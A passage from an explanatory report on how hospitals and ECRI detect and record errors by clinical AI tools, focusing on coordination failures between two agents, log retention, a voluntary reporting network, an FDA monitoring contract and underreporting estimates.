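The six-month minimum may also be too short. If the woman's rivaroxaban ended after a few months with nothing to replace it, and she had a stroke a year later, a hospital that kept logs only that long would have deleted the log needed to find out why.

The US device rule covers only products that count as medical devices, which excludes many note-writing and booking tools. It also doesn't require hospitals to report a malfunction that harmed nobody, so a double order that the ward doctor caught at 10:25 would probably go unreported.

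### ECRI's reporting network

Voluntary reporting could fill part of that gap. On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026), a US patient safety organization, extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses that involve AI. Clinicians, other healthcare providers and health systems nationwide can report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or created a risk, even if someone caught the problem before it reached a patient. The service is free and confidential. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If ECRI identifies a hazard, it warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

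A conflict between two agents fits that description, although ECRI's announcement does not mention failures between AI tools. ECRI's investigators could identify such a conflict only if they knew that a second tool was involved and could obtain both tools' traces, but the person reporting the failure may know about only one tool. For example, a doctor who finds an unexpected rivaroxaban order might report the thrombosis agent, whose log would show a correct check, a correct indication and a standard dose.

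ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and the answers are impressions, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The share who were unsure is more informative, because these respondents are responsible for knowing about such errors.

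In December 2026, ECRI announced a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration to monitor AI medical devices in hospitals. The agency has authorized more than 1,600 such devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results in an online tool, which should show whether a device performs worse in hospitals than it did in earlier tests. But if the tool rates each device separately, it could miss harm that arises only when two devices treat the same patient. Tests of single infusion controllers miss such harm for the same reason.

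### What an absence of reports would mean

A hospital with no reported injuries from coordination errors may still have had some. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites data from the Office of Inspector General, a US government watchdog, suggesting that about half of patient safety events and harms go unreported. ECRI attributes underreporting to complicated reporting systems and to staff not feeling safe raising concerns.

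For an injury to be recorded as a coordination error, someone must also suspect that AI contributed to it, realize that more than one agent was involved, and have a trace of what passed between them. If coordination errors injured 100 patients and staff reported half of the injuries, suspected AI in a third of those reports, and had adequate traces for a fifth of the suspected cases, only about three injuries would be recorded as coordination errors. The half comes from general data on reporting, while the other two fractions are guesses. The true number could be higher or lower, but each step can only remove cases.

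The count of known cases would also be a poor guide to risk. ECRI points out that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong or misleading outputs, or how often those outputs reach patients. Even a complete list of injuries would not give an injury rate without the number of patients whom groups of agents treated.

Hospitals could improve the evidence on coordination errors by adding a question to their incident forms about which other AI tools read or changed the patient's record before the event. They would also need to save those tools' traces on the day of the report, before they are routinely deleted.
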